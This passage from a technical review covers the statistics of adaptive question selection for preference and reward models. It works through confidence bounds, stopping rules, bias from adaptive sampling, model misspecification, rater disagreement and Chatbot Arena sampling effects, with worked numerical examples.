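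The constant κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over all the weights and feature differences that the analyst allows. It is 4 when every comparison is even, 21 when the most lopsided one has a 95% favourite, and 1,001 when that favourite wins 99.9% of the time. κ is about 150 if the limits on the weights allow score gaps of up to 5, and about 22,000 if they allow gaps of up to 10. Using Λ in place of V removes κ from the bound on the weights, since Λ already includes p(1 − p). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that κ then reappears in the bounds on how well a system performs when it acts on the estimate.

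### Stopping at a required precision

Much sharper results exist for a single unknown number. In *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) consider a test-taker of ability θ who answers a question of difficulty x correctly with probability f(θ − x), where f is a known increasing curve. The goal is to estimate θ within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few questions as possible. The rule is to ask the question that is most informative at the current estimate. When f is logistic, this is Chang and Ying's rule of matching difficulty to estimated ability, and Kim and colleagues' method-of-moments estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate.

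They prove that, as δ approaches zero, any method whose estimate also converges to the truth needs on average at least about

2 ln(1/δ) / (I ε²)

questions when ε is small, where I is the largest possible information per answer. Their rule reaches this limit. To break the circle between design and estimate, they show that the early answers bring the estimate within √ε of the truth and keep it there with high probability. From then on, the questions are nearly optimal.

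Kim and colleagues base their stopping rule on Ville's inequality. It implies that a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. Kim and colleagues construct a measure of evidence that behaves like this gambler's fortune, and stop when the evidence against both θ̂ − ε and θ̂ + ε reaches 2/δ. For δ = 0.05 the threshold is 40, so the chance of a wrong stop is at most 2.5% on each side, however often the designer checks.

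In simulations with the logistic curve, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the rule stopped after an average of 792 questions.

| Difficulty of the questions | Average number asked |
|---|---|
| Always equal to the true ability | 785 |
| Equal to the current estimate | 792 |
| Random, within 1 point of the true ability | 849 |
| Always 1 point above the true ability | 1,003 |

The adaptive rule does less than 1% worse than always asking at the true ability, which would require knowing the answer in advance. Stopping with a guarantee roughly doubles the number of questions. The normal approximation gives about 384, and when Kim and colleagues fixed the length at 400, the adaptive estimate missed by more than 0.2 in only 4.8% of 100,000 runs. The Robbins–Monro algorithm, a much older method that raises or lowers the difficulty after each answer by smaller and smaller steps, needed 792 questions, the same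 as the adaptive rule.

In this model, the adaptive rule is asymptotically better than uniform sampling at every ability within the range of difficulties. The advantage is only 7% in the table because the random questions were centred on the true ability. If the designer had spread them over 5 points on either side, they would have given, on average, two fifths as much information as the adaptive rule's questions, and uniform sampling would have needed about 2.5 times as many. Kim and colleagues' theorems assume one parameter, a known curve and freely adjustable difficulty, and they leave the case of several parameters open.

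### Predicting every winner

Zhao and Jun instead aim to predict the more probable winner of every comparison in the pool. For this purpose, a comparison is settled once the confidence interval for the gap between its two options excludes zero. An interval from 2 to 6 therefore settles a comparison, even though it is much wider than an interval from −0.1 to 0.2, which does not. The D- and G-criteria depend on the widths of these intervals, so Zhao and Jun argue that these criteria waste answers on settled comparisons.

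If M is the average information per answer at the true weights, the difficulty of a problem in their analysis is

ρ* = the smallest possible value, over all designs, of maxₓ xᵀM⁻¹x / (xᵀθ*)².

Suppose each of 100 comparisons has its own weight, and the true gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the other. Uniform sampling divides the answers equally and gives a maximum of about 40,100. The best design gives 44% of the answers to the close comparison and lowers the maximum to about 900. If all 100 gaps were 0.1, uniform sampling would be the best design, and the maximum would again be about 40,100. The best design therefore improves on uniform sampling only when a few comparisons are much closer than the rest.

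Their first algorithm starts with a warm-up batch from a G-optimal design. In each later round, it designs a batch for the unsettled comparisons, refits the model, removes the comparisons whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, and then halves the threshold. The confidence bound requires a fixed design, so the algorithm ends by repeating all the questions from these rounds and fitting the reward model to the new answers alone. This doubles the number of answers the rounds require and works only if the raters' second answers are independent of their first.

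The number of answers is at most of order ρ*, multiplied by logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the bound valid. The warm-up term grows like κk², even if the comparisons are easy to settle, and the designer has to know a limit on κ beforehand. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same guarantee. The ρ* term matches this lower bound up to logarithms, a numerical constant and a factor that depends on the largest true gap, which is 2.8 for a gap of 3 and 19 for a gap of 5. "Near-optimal" therefore applies only to the ρ* term, and only when the comparisons are not too lopsided.

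Zhao and Jun's second algorithm greedily chooses the comparison with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap. Its choice depends on how wide the intervals are. In the example with θ̂ = (1, 0) and Λ = diag(4, 1), it chooses (0, 1), as uncertainty sampling does, if the half-widths are one standard error, and (2, 2), as the D-optimal rule does, if they are 1.96 standard errors.

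The analysis of this rule covers only separate weights, with every true gap equal to 1 except one of size ε. In that case, the rule needs on the order of k + 1/ε² answers, ignoring logarithms, while a rule that always asks the most uncertain comparison needs k/ε². That second rule divides the questions almost equally here, so uniform sampling would do about as badly.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They trained only a linear layer on features from a frozen language model, Gemma 2, adding 50 new answers per batch. Over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. The D-optimal rule did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the levelling off to the D-optimal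 rule ignoring the answers, although their formula for the rule includes the current estimate, which depends on those answers.

They also used the trained models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. Average scores were higher for the greedy rule at every budget, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. They tested a simplified version of the first algorithm on 100 artificial comparisons, 40 of which had small gaps and shared one direction. This gave the pool the uneven difficulty for which the theory predicts the algorithm will do well. The algorithm settled more comparisons than any other method at about 10,000 and 20,000 answers. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the others because it concentrated on the 40 close comparisons and neglected the other directions.

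### Comparing whole courses of action

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study learning from comparisons of trajectories, such as two attempts by a robot to complete a task. The goal is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that raters would like. The learner fits θ̂, draws a random θ from a normal distribution around it, and trains a policy as if the random value were true. This method, called randomised exploration, makes the learner try behaviour that might be good without solving the intractable problem of finding the most uncertain policy.

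A version designed purely to explore has a rater compare every pair of trajectories it generates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of κk³/ε² comparisons are enough for it to find a policy within ε of the best. Doubling the number of features, k, multiplies this bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four. The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards linear in the features, and that the reinforcement-learning algorithm reliably finds a near-optimal policy for any reward.

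Another version adds experimental design. The learner collects pairs without asking about them until asking about each one once would increase the determinant of V by a set factor. It then selects questions from these pairs by a greedy D-optimal rule that ignores p(1 − p) and allows repeats. It stops when the determinant is as large as asking about every pair once would have made it. If a few pairs are particularly informative, this takes fewer questions than asking about every pair once.

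The saving is not guaranteed. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues, which implies that the number of questions must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, to keep the total shortfall in reward at order √T. The bound from Schlaginhaufen's group is no better with design than without it. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with computer-generated preferences and ten runs, the version with design needed far fewer questions and reached the highest reward. The alternatives asked about every pair, so the experiment does not show whether a random subset of the same size would have done as well.

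### Why adaptive averages are biased

Adaptive selection can bias an estimate even if the raters answer exactly as the model assumes. Suppose two new options each beat a reference option half the time. A designer compares each with the reference once, then repeats the comparison for the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. If the first option wins its first comparison, it gets another, and its observed win rate averages 0.75. If both options lose, the first gets another comparison and averages 0.25. If the first loses and the second wins, the first stays at zero. These cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the first option's observed win rate is 0.4375 on average, below its true rate of 0.5.

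Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that a rule that selects options adaptively produces averages that are too low in expectation if it meets two general conditions. First, a higher average for an option, with everything else equal, never makes the rule less likely to select it. Second, when the rule does not select an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it selects. The bias then applies to every option, unless the number of times the rule selects it does not depend on its own results. A lucky start attracts more data, which pulls the average back towards the truth, while an unlucky start often remains uncorrected.

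In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a purely greedy rule sometimes stopped selecting the best option, and the bias in that option's average levelled off instead of disappearing. A rule that allowed for uncertainty quickly removed the bias in the best option's average, but the other options' averages could stay too low for a long time.

Maximising information does not satisfy the first condition, because the rule does not favour options that win. If raters compare each new option only with a fixed reference, the D-optimal rule spreads questions evenly whatever the answers are, so each option's win rate is unbiased. In larger pools, the choice of question depends on earlier answers, and win rates can be biased up or down. For example, a rule that stops after a win makes the win rate too high. Fitting the final model to a separate, non-adaptive sample avoids the selection bias but does not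 use the adaptive answers.

### When ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the estimation error divided by its standard error is approximately normal. That can fail when the amount of information depends on the same random errors that shift the estimate. *Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated clinical trial of two identical treatments. Under one rule, 90% of patients received the treatment that was ahead and the rest received a random one. By symmetry, each treatment should receive half of the 1,000 patients on average, but most runs strongly favoured one treatment, depending on early luck.

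In 5,000 simulated trials with this rule and two others, the usual 95% intervals did not reliably contain the true value 95% of the time. The errors were skewed because the treatment averages were too low. A related effect of adaptive selection can inflate reported reliability in school assessment.

The intervals recover under a stability condition due to Lai and Wei. For least squares, there must be a sequence of matrices Aₙ, fixed in advance, such that

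Aₙ⁻¹ V^(1/2) → I,

and no single observation may dominate the total. In other words, the information, suitably scaled, has to settle to a limit that does not depend on luck. The total may grow at any rate that makes the estimate consistent, but two runs of the same experiment must eventually collect nearly the same information. The greedy D-optimal rule for the Bradley–Terry model meets the corresponding requirement, because its average information converges to that of the best design.

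Settling can be very slow. Some rules for choosing treatments give an inferior treatment to only about C ln n of n patients, for a constant C. Such a rule can satisfy the condition, but Deshpande and colleagues note that the normal approximation then improves only at the rate 1/√(ln n), which is still 0.27 after a million patients.

The first of three main repairs is to use intervals based on concentration inequalities, like the finite-sample bounds above, which are valid at every sample size. In the simulated trials, these intervals contained the true value almost 100% of the time, whatever coverage the researchers requested, so they were wider than necessary. The second, Deshpande and colleagues' own method, adds a correction to the least-squares estimate that reduces its bias but increases its variance. Its intervals came closer to the requested coverage, and were wider than the ordinary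 ones but often narrower than the concentration intervals. Their theory covers linear regression.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, cover logistic regression as well. They multiply each answer's contribution to the log-likelihood by

√(probability under a fixed reference rule / probability under the adaptive rule).

This makes each term's conditional variance independent of the adaptive probabilities, so the total is stable by construction. Under further conditions, the intervals are uniformly valid, meaning that their coverage approaches the stated level even in the worst case at each sample size, such as when two options are almost tied.

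The method needs a rule that chooses at random with known probabilities. The greedy D-optimal rule selects one comparison with certainty, so the weights are useless unless the designer adds randomness. Even then, weighting can lose much of what the adaptive rule gained. Suppose the designer asks a uniformly random comparison from a pool of 100 10% of the time and the greedy choice otherwise. With a uniform reference rule, an answer to the greedy choice has weight 0.11 and an answer to any other comparison has weight 3.2. A better reference rule would reduce the loss.

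### A first stage that stays small

Many experiments have only two stages, a small pilot and a large main study. Flournoy, May and Tommasi (2018) analyse this case in *The Effects of Adaptation on Maximum Likelihood Inference for Non-Linear Models*, for numerical outcomes with normally distributed noise. The first stage has a fixed number of observations, and the second uses the design that would be best if the first estimate were right. The maximum likelihood estimate from all the data is still consistent as the second stage grows. However, the extra observations don't correct a design chosen from a wrong pilot estimate, so the information per observation converges to a random limit. The scaled estimation error converges to a mixture of normal distributions, one for each design that the pilot could have led to.

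The same reasoning applies to comparisons, because the second stage is an ordinary fixed design once the pilot is over. Suppose a single weight has a true value of 1, and the pilot's estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.4. If the estimate is 1, the designer chooses x = 2.4, which gives information of 0.44 per answer and a standard error of 0.048 after 1,000 answers. If it is 0.4, the designer chooses x = 6, and the information per answer falls to 0.09 and the standard error rises to 0.106.

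If the analyst uses the average information over both cases, the nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 99% of the time after a good pilot and 74% after a bad one, or 87% overall. Using the realised information, meaning the information from the design actually chosen, gives 95% in both cases because the second-stage errors are independent of the design. In the clinical trial with two identical treatments, by contrast, the errors influence the design throughout.

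This suggests a simple way to keep ordinary theory, which is to choose all the new questions using only earlier data and then treat them as fixed. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) takes this approach, fixing the features and the share of each question before the new answers arrive. This keeps the new answers from distorting the design, but it also prevents the designer from adapting to them.

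### The cold start

An adaptive rule chooses its early questions using its least accurate estimates. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the designer begins with five answers at a feature difference of x = 1. In 21% of cases all five answers agree, and the estimate is infinite. In another 39% they split three to two, and the estimate is 0.41 or −0.41. With either estimate, the D-optimal rule next asks for a feature difference of about 5.9 in absolute value, which gives only 21% of the information that the best question would give. With 50 answers instead of five, an estimate one standard error too low would still lead to a question with 79% of the best question's information, and an estimate one standard error too high would lead to one with 90%.

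A common remedy is therefore to delay adaptation. *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021) starts with uniform questions and then selects greedily. In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) suggest a burn-in of as many answers as there are features, though without a prior that is still too few for a unique finite estimate. The classical alternative, described in the review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, is to design the first batch around a best guess at the parameters and then update in stages.

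A prior is another remedy, but it should inform the choice of the next question as well as the estimate. With a normal prior of mean zero and variance one, five agreeing answers give an estimate of 1.18 and a sensible next question, but a split of three to two gives an estimate of 0.22. Treating 0.22 as the true value leads to x = 10.8, which provides less than 1% of the available information. Averaging over the posterior avoids such extreme choices.

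Asking some random questions throughout protects against errors that survive the first batch. If 10% of the questions are random, information in every direction grows at least a tenth as fast as in a fully random design. The other 90% can follow the adaptive rule, which limits the loss of efficiency. The share of random questions can also fall over time. For example, a rule can meet the condition for Deshpande and colleagues' correction if its number of random questions grows like a large enough multiple of √n.

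### When the number of options grows

Most of these bounds assume a fixed number of weights. When each option has its own score, every new option adds a parameter, so more data may not make the estimates more precise. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved in 1999 that the maximum likelihood estimates can still be consistent as the number of options grows, if raters compare every pair and the strongest option is not too much stronger than the weakest. One answer per pair is enough. With 1,000 options, that gives 999 answers about each option, which brings the standard error of a score to about 0.06 if the options are evenly matched, but it takes 499,500 answers in total.

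When the budget is so limited that each option appears in only ten comparisons, the standard error of its score is at least about 0.6, whether there are 100 options or a million. With 500 answers and 1,000 options, each option appears once on average. Linking 1,000 options takes at least 999 comparisons, so no rule for choosing comparisons can estimate all the separate scores from 500.

This is why reward models need shared features, which make an answer about one pair informative about every other pair that differs in the same features. With ten features and 500 answers, the average of w xᵀΛ⁻¹x over the comparisons asked is 10/500 = 0.02. If w is about 0.2, a typical score gap has a standard error of about 0.32, however many responses there are. With the 4,096 last-layer features of LLaMA 7B, reaching the same standard error would take 204,800 answers, unless a penalty or some other structure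 reduces the number of directions that matter.

Bergström and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for ordering options with shared features. The probability that more than a given share of pairs is in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of answers, at a rate set by the pair whose predicted outcome is most uncertain. A sharper version of the bound depends on the unknown θ*, while the version an analyst can compute from the data has an extra factor of k in the exponent. If the features miss something that raters care about, the ranking may be wrong no matter how many answers are collected, so Bergström and colleagues also propose a hybrid model that adds a separate term for each option.

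## What the estimate means when the preference model is wrong

Every consistency theorem so far assumes that the preference model describes the raters correctly for some parameter θ*. When the model is misspecified, no such parameter exists. The estimate usually still converges, but its limit depends on which comparisons the raters answered, and an adaptive rule selects those comparisons.

### The limit of the estimate

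Let p(x) be the real probability that raters pick the first option in a comparison with feature difference x, and let ξ(x) be the share of questions that concern x. After many answers, the average log-likelihood per answer is close to

Σₓ ξ(x) [ p(x) ln σ(θᵀx) + (1 − p(x)) ln(1 − σ(θᵀx)) ].

For each x, the bracket equals a constant minus

p(x) ln[ p(x) / σ(θᵀx) ] + (1 − p(x)) ln[ (1 − p(x)) / (1 − σ(θᵀx)) ].

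This second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probability and the model's. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The maximum likelihood estimate therefore converges to the θ that minimizes the average divergence over the comparisons asked. Statisticians call this θ the pseudo-true parameter. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits the proof of convergence to Huber (1967) and White (1982). The martingale argument still holds with the real p(x) in place of the model's, so the result also covers adaptive designs whose shares ξ converge.

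Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

Σₓ ξ(x) (p(x) − σ(θᵀx)) x = 0.

If the model is correct, θ* makes every term zero, so the shares don't matter. Otherwise, the errors have to cancel each other out, and how they do so depends on the shares.

### A straight line through three points

Suppose three explanations contain 0, 1 and 2 worked examples. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 1, because the first example helps and the second adds nothing. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, so the explanations with one and two examples each beat the one with none 73% of the time. The analyst assumes that the reward is θ times the number of examples.

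If raters only compare 0 with 1, the fitted gap θ has to equal 1. If they only compare 0 with 2, the fitted gap 2θ has to equal 1, so θ is 0.5. An even mix of the two gives the equation

[σ(1) − σ(θ)] + 2[σ(1) − σ(2θ)] = 0,

whose solution is about 0.61.

| Comparisons asked | Limit of θ | Predicted wins, 1 over 0 (truth 73%) | Predicted wins, 2 over 0 (truth 73%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
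| 0 with 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| Half of each | 0.61 | 65% | 77% |
| 1 with 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

More data only makes each laboratory's estimate more precise. After 10,000 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.52 for a laboratory that only compared 0 with 2, and from about 0.58 to 0.64 for one that used the even mix. The intervals do not overlap, although neither laboratory miscalculated.

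If the pool contains the pairs 0–1 and 0–2, the D-optimal rule chooses 0–2 whenever its estimate is between −1.66 and 1.66. It therefore ends up choosing 0–2 almost every time, and the estimate converges to 0.5. At that value the line fits the 0–2 answers perfectly, so more answers to that pair would never show that the line is wrong.

### When luck decides the limit

The estimate can also have more than one possible limit under this rule. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, because a second example does some harm. Comparing 0 with 1 gives a slope of 3, and comparing 0 with 2 gives a slope of 1. The D-optimal rule selects 0–1 when the estimated slope is above 1.66 and 0–2 when it is below. A high early estimate leads to comparisons that push the estimate towards 3, while a low one leads to comparisons that push it towards 1. Ten starting answers to each pair give an estimate of roughly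 1.5, with a standard error above 0.5, so the limit the experiment reaches depends on chance. But when the model is correct, the results of Freise and colleagues ensure that the estimate converges to the true value whatever guess guides the choices.

Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2025), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, point out that when the model is wrong and the mix of observations changes, the quantity being estimated may not be well defined. They therefore specify a fixed distribution of questions and define the target as the model's best fit under it. On partly simulated data from an osteoarthritis study, their method kept false positives at the intended rate, while existing methods for adaptive data gave intervals that missed the target too often.

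The pseudo-true value, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls "the actual target of the fitting procedure", may be of little use even when it is well defined. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) shows that, for a class of linear problems, it is relevant to a Bayesian decision-maker only in special cases. In the first example, a slope of 0.61 gives the best line for an even mix of two pairs, but anyone who uses it to choose between explanations 1 and 2 will wrongly conclude that 2 is better.

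A poorly fitting model can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose every rater ranks explanation 1 first, 2 second and 0 last, and always chooses accordingly. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted slope is about 0.76, so the line gives 2 a higher reward than 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report a theorem that such reversals can happen with linear rewards under the logistic loss and many other losses.

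### Raters who disagree

Disagreement among raters makes the Bradley–Terry model wrong for the group even if each rater follows it exactly. Suppose half the raters score A 4 above B and B 4 above C, while the other half are indifferent. Overall, A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two pairs predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but A actually wins 75% of the time because the indifferent half still choose at random. The estimated gap between A and C is 2.1 if raters compare A with B and B with C, but 1.1 if they compare A with C directly.

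The order of the options can change too. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of beating a random draw from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. This result assumes unlimited data, a separate score fitted to each response, and two independent draws from that distribution in each comparison. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, and the ranking it gives depends on which responses serve as opponents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the scores depend partly on how the comparisons were sampled.

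In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct a population in which oversampling one option reverses the order of the other two. A numerical version has the following scores.

| Raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Across all raters, a beats b 69% of the time. Both usually lose to c, but b beats c 5.6% of the time and a only 4.2%, because the minority strongly prefers b. If raters compare every pair equally often, a gets a higher fitted score than b. But if a and b are each compared with c more than about 28 times as often as with each other, b gets the higher fitted score, even though its average score across raters is 0.25 and a's is 0.95.

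Gölz and colleagues apply this concern to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two anonymous language models and a leaderboard ranks the models using the Bradley–Terry model. They warn that the ranking is sensitive to which models are paired, and that the site oversamples new and highly ranked models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists unbiased sampling of pairs among the assumptions behind the site's scores. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, uneven sampling that met the earlier conditions for consistency would not bias the ranking in the long run.

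Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons and also favours responses with a high average win rate against the sampled ones. They found that, with more than two responses, preferences can have a consistent order and yet the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. The method preserves the order under every sampling distribution if preferences are stronger between responses further apart in it, as they are in the Bradley–Terry model. If one response beats each of the others more than half the time, some sampling distribution puts it first. Their proof uses a distribution that gives more weight to better responses.

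Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. With equal sampling, B scores highest because it does so well against C. If the pool holds three nearly identical versions of B, A scores highest, because each version of B now faces C in a smaller share of its comparisons. This is a realistic problem because language models often produce many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the designer has to decide how to measure similarity.

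### Cycles, order and tired raters

Disagreement among raters can also produce cycles. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters, each with a consistent ranking. If they rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted model gives all three answers the same score. If the designer never asks about A and C, the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the real figure is 33%.

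Position effects matter most when the design influences the order of presentation. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and whichever response comes first wins 60% of the time. If the software always shows the current favourite first, that favourite appears to lead by 0.41 in log-odds. Randomising the order removes this error without requiring more answers. Language models used as raters are also affected by position, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that their intransitive choices were strongly correlated with position differences.

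Fatigue makes the timing of a question matter. If tired raters answer at random 30% of the time, a 73% favourite wins only 66% of its comparisons, and the estimated score gap is 0.67 instead of 1. If questions are asked in random order, this affects all pairs alike. But an adaptive rule that starts with pairs that have a clear favourite and moves on to close ones will make the later pairs seem closer than they are.

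Raters also differ in how noisy they are. One common extension gives each rater u a reliability γ_u and replaces the probability σ(s_A − s_B) with σ(γ_u(s_A − s_B)). *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that a rater with γ_u near zero answers almost at random, and that the fit gives those answers little weight. If the model omits γ_u and different pairs go to different raters, the estimated scores of items compared by a noisy rater will be too close together.

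### A test on 1.8 million votes

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured one departure from the preference model on Chatbot Arena. They suspected that raters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than the score gap implies. They multiplied the gap by a factor k for each type of pair, with k = 1 for unrelated models, and estimated the factors together with the scores.

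For pairs of versions of the same model, k was 1.37, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. It was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other pairs from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. The estimate for versions fell to 1.21 when the researchers kept all ties, and a later, much smaller data release gave weaker evidence in the same direction.

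This matters for adaptive selection because rules that favour close contests will often pair relatives, whose stretched odds would then count for more in the fit. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between relatives but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### Weighting the answers

An analyst who knows which distribution of comparisons matters can reweight the answers to match it. Each answer's weight is the comparison's share in the target distribution divided by its probability under the adaptive rule. Suppose the rule in the three-position example asks about the pair 0–2 with probability 0.9 and the pair 0–1 with probability 0.1. The unweighted slope estimate tends to about 0.51. If the target is an even mix, the weights are 0.56 for 0–2 and 5 for 0–1, and the weighted estimate tends to 0.61, the same value as under even sampling.

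Weighting increases the variance, because a tenth of the answers now carry half the weight. In this example, the weighted estimate needs about 46% more answers than an even mix would for the same precision, so an analyst who wants the even mix would do better to ask for it from the start.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a finite pool in which each item can be asked only once. With N items in the pool and M answers in total, the mth answer gets the weight

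1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ],

where q is the probability with which the rule chose that item. Uniform selection gives every answer a weight of one, and so does asking about the entire pool. The weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss over the population, for any fixed θ, as long as every unanswered item has a positive chance of selection. Like the weights of Zhang and colleagues, these therefore require a rule with some randomness, for example one whose selection probabilities depend on the scores.

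Weighting helped in Farquhar and colleagues' linear regression, where a straight line had to approximate a curve. In neural networks that classified images, it removed the intended bias but did not improve the results, and sometimes made them slightly worse. Their explanation is that overfitting makes a flexible network's training loss too low, while active selection makes it too high by favouring difficult items. These errors partly cancel, and weighting removes only the second.

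### Robust designs and random questions

A design can also allow for model error in advance. The D-optimal rule is based only on variance, while a robust design has more variance but limits the bias that a plausible model error could cause. It typically spreads the questions more widely and includes some that could show the model is wrong.

In the three-position example, that means asking about 0–1 as well as 0–2. If the slope of 0.5 were correct, splitting the questions evenly between the two pairs would take 54% more answers than asking only about 0–2 to reach the same precision. In return, 100 answers to 0–1 would typically show explanation 1 winning 73% of the time, where the line predicts 62%, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors.

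A small share of random questions serves the same purpose with fewer resources, but it hardly changes the estimate. If 10% of the questions are random and the rest concern 0–2, the slope converges to 0.51 instead of 0.5. The random answers are more useful as a separate test set, or to supply the positive probabilities that weighting requires.

### Richer models

The most direct remedy is a better formula. Giving each explanation its own reward solves the three-position problem, because any design that keeps asking about both pairs then recovers the rewards 1 and 1. The drawback is that this adds a second parameter, and realistic problems may need thousands more.

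Making the rewards more flexible cannot resolve disagreement between raters, because the Borda result already allows every response its own score. A richer model would have to describe the different groups of raters, and one comparison from each rater is not enough to do this. If A and B each win half the time, the raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. But for linear rewards, Halpern and colleagues describe a result that needs only two comparisons per rater under mild conditions. Either way, the designer has to record who gave which answer and ask the same people more than once.

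Another option is to model the probability of each pairwise choice directly, without scores. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, but it doesn't provide a single reward to maximise.

### Choosing the rater as well as the comparison

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate reliability for each topic and choose the comparison and the rater together. If rater j has reliability β on the topic of a comparison, the probability of choosing the first response is σ(βθᵀx), and the answer adds

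β² p(1 − p) xxᵀ

to the information. The method then applies the usual D-optimal cycle to every available combination of comparison and rater.

A less reliable rater can be the better choice. For a given gap g = θᵀx, the information is greatest when βg is about 2.40, as in the earlier calculation for x. If the gap is 3, a rater with β = 2 will almost certainly make the predicted choice. A rater with β = 0.8 provides about five times as much information, because that rater errs often enough for the error rate to show how large the gap is.

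Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal and D-optimal over all combinations of comparison and rater, assuming the reliabilities are known and the model is true. They tested the method in a simulation with five weights, 20 raters and 1,000 answers, and on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses that records who gave each rating. From PRISM they built 42,306 comparisons and grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics. They trained a linear reward on 3,072 features from the language model Gemma 7B, with a budget of 5,000 answers. They then used each reward to pick the best of the two to four responses to each question and averaged the human scores of the chosen responses.

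| What the design selects | Simulation: distance from true weights | PRISM: mean human score, batches of 50 | PRISM: mean human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Selecting both performed best throughout, and the differences on PRISM were statistically significant. On RewardBench, a set of tests for reward models, the dual method also had the highest accuracy in most categories. With batches of 50, for example, it chose the better response in 91% of the easy AlpacaEval cases, compared with 79% for random selection.

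On PRISM, the gain over random selection was only about one point with batches of 50 and half a point with batches of 100, and selecting only the comparison did worse than random selection. In the simulation, every true weight was ½ or −½, so setting all the weights to zero would have given a distance of 1.12, smaller than that of any method in the table.

The method requires a reliability for each of the 308 combinations of cluster and topic (14 × 22). Liu and colleagues estimated these from preference data and then treated them as known. To fix the scale, they set every cluster's reliability to one on the first topic, which assumes that all clusters are equally reliable on that topic. They note that poor estimates may require more calibration data. In a simulation, adding random errors to the reliabilities used for selection changed the results little, but the errors were always positive.

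A larger limitation is that the model assumes all raters share the same θ. Raters can differ in how noisy they are but not in what they prefer. A group that consistently prefers short answers when others prefer long ones would need a negative β, which the model rules out. The model would instead give that group a very low reliability, and the design would mostly stop assigning it comparisons.

### How much the dependence matters

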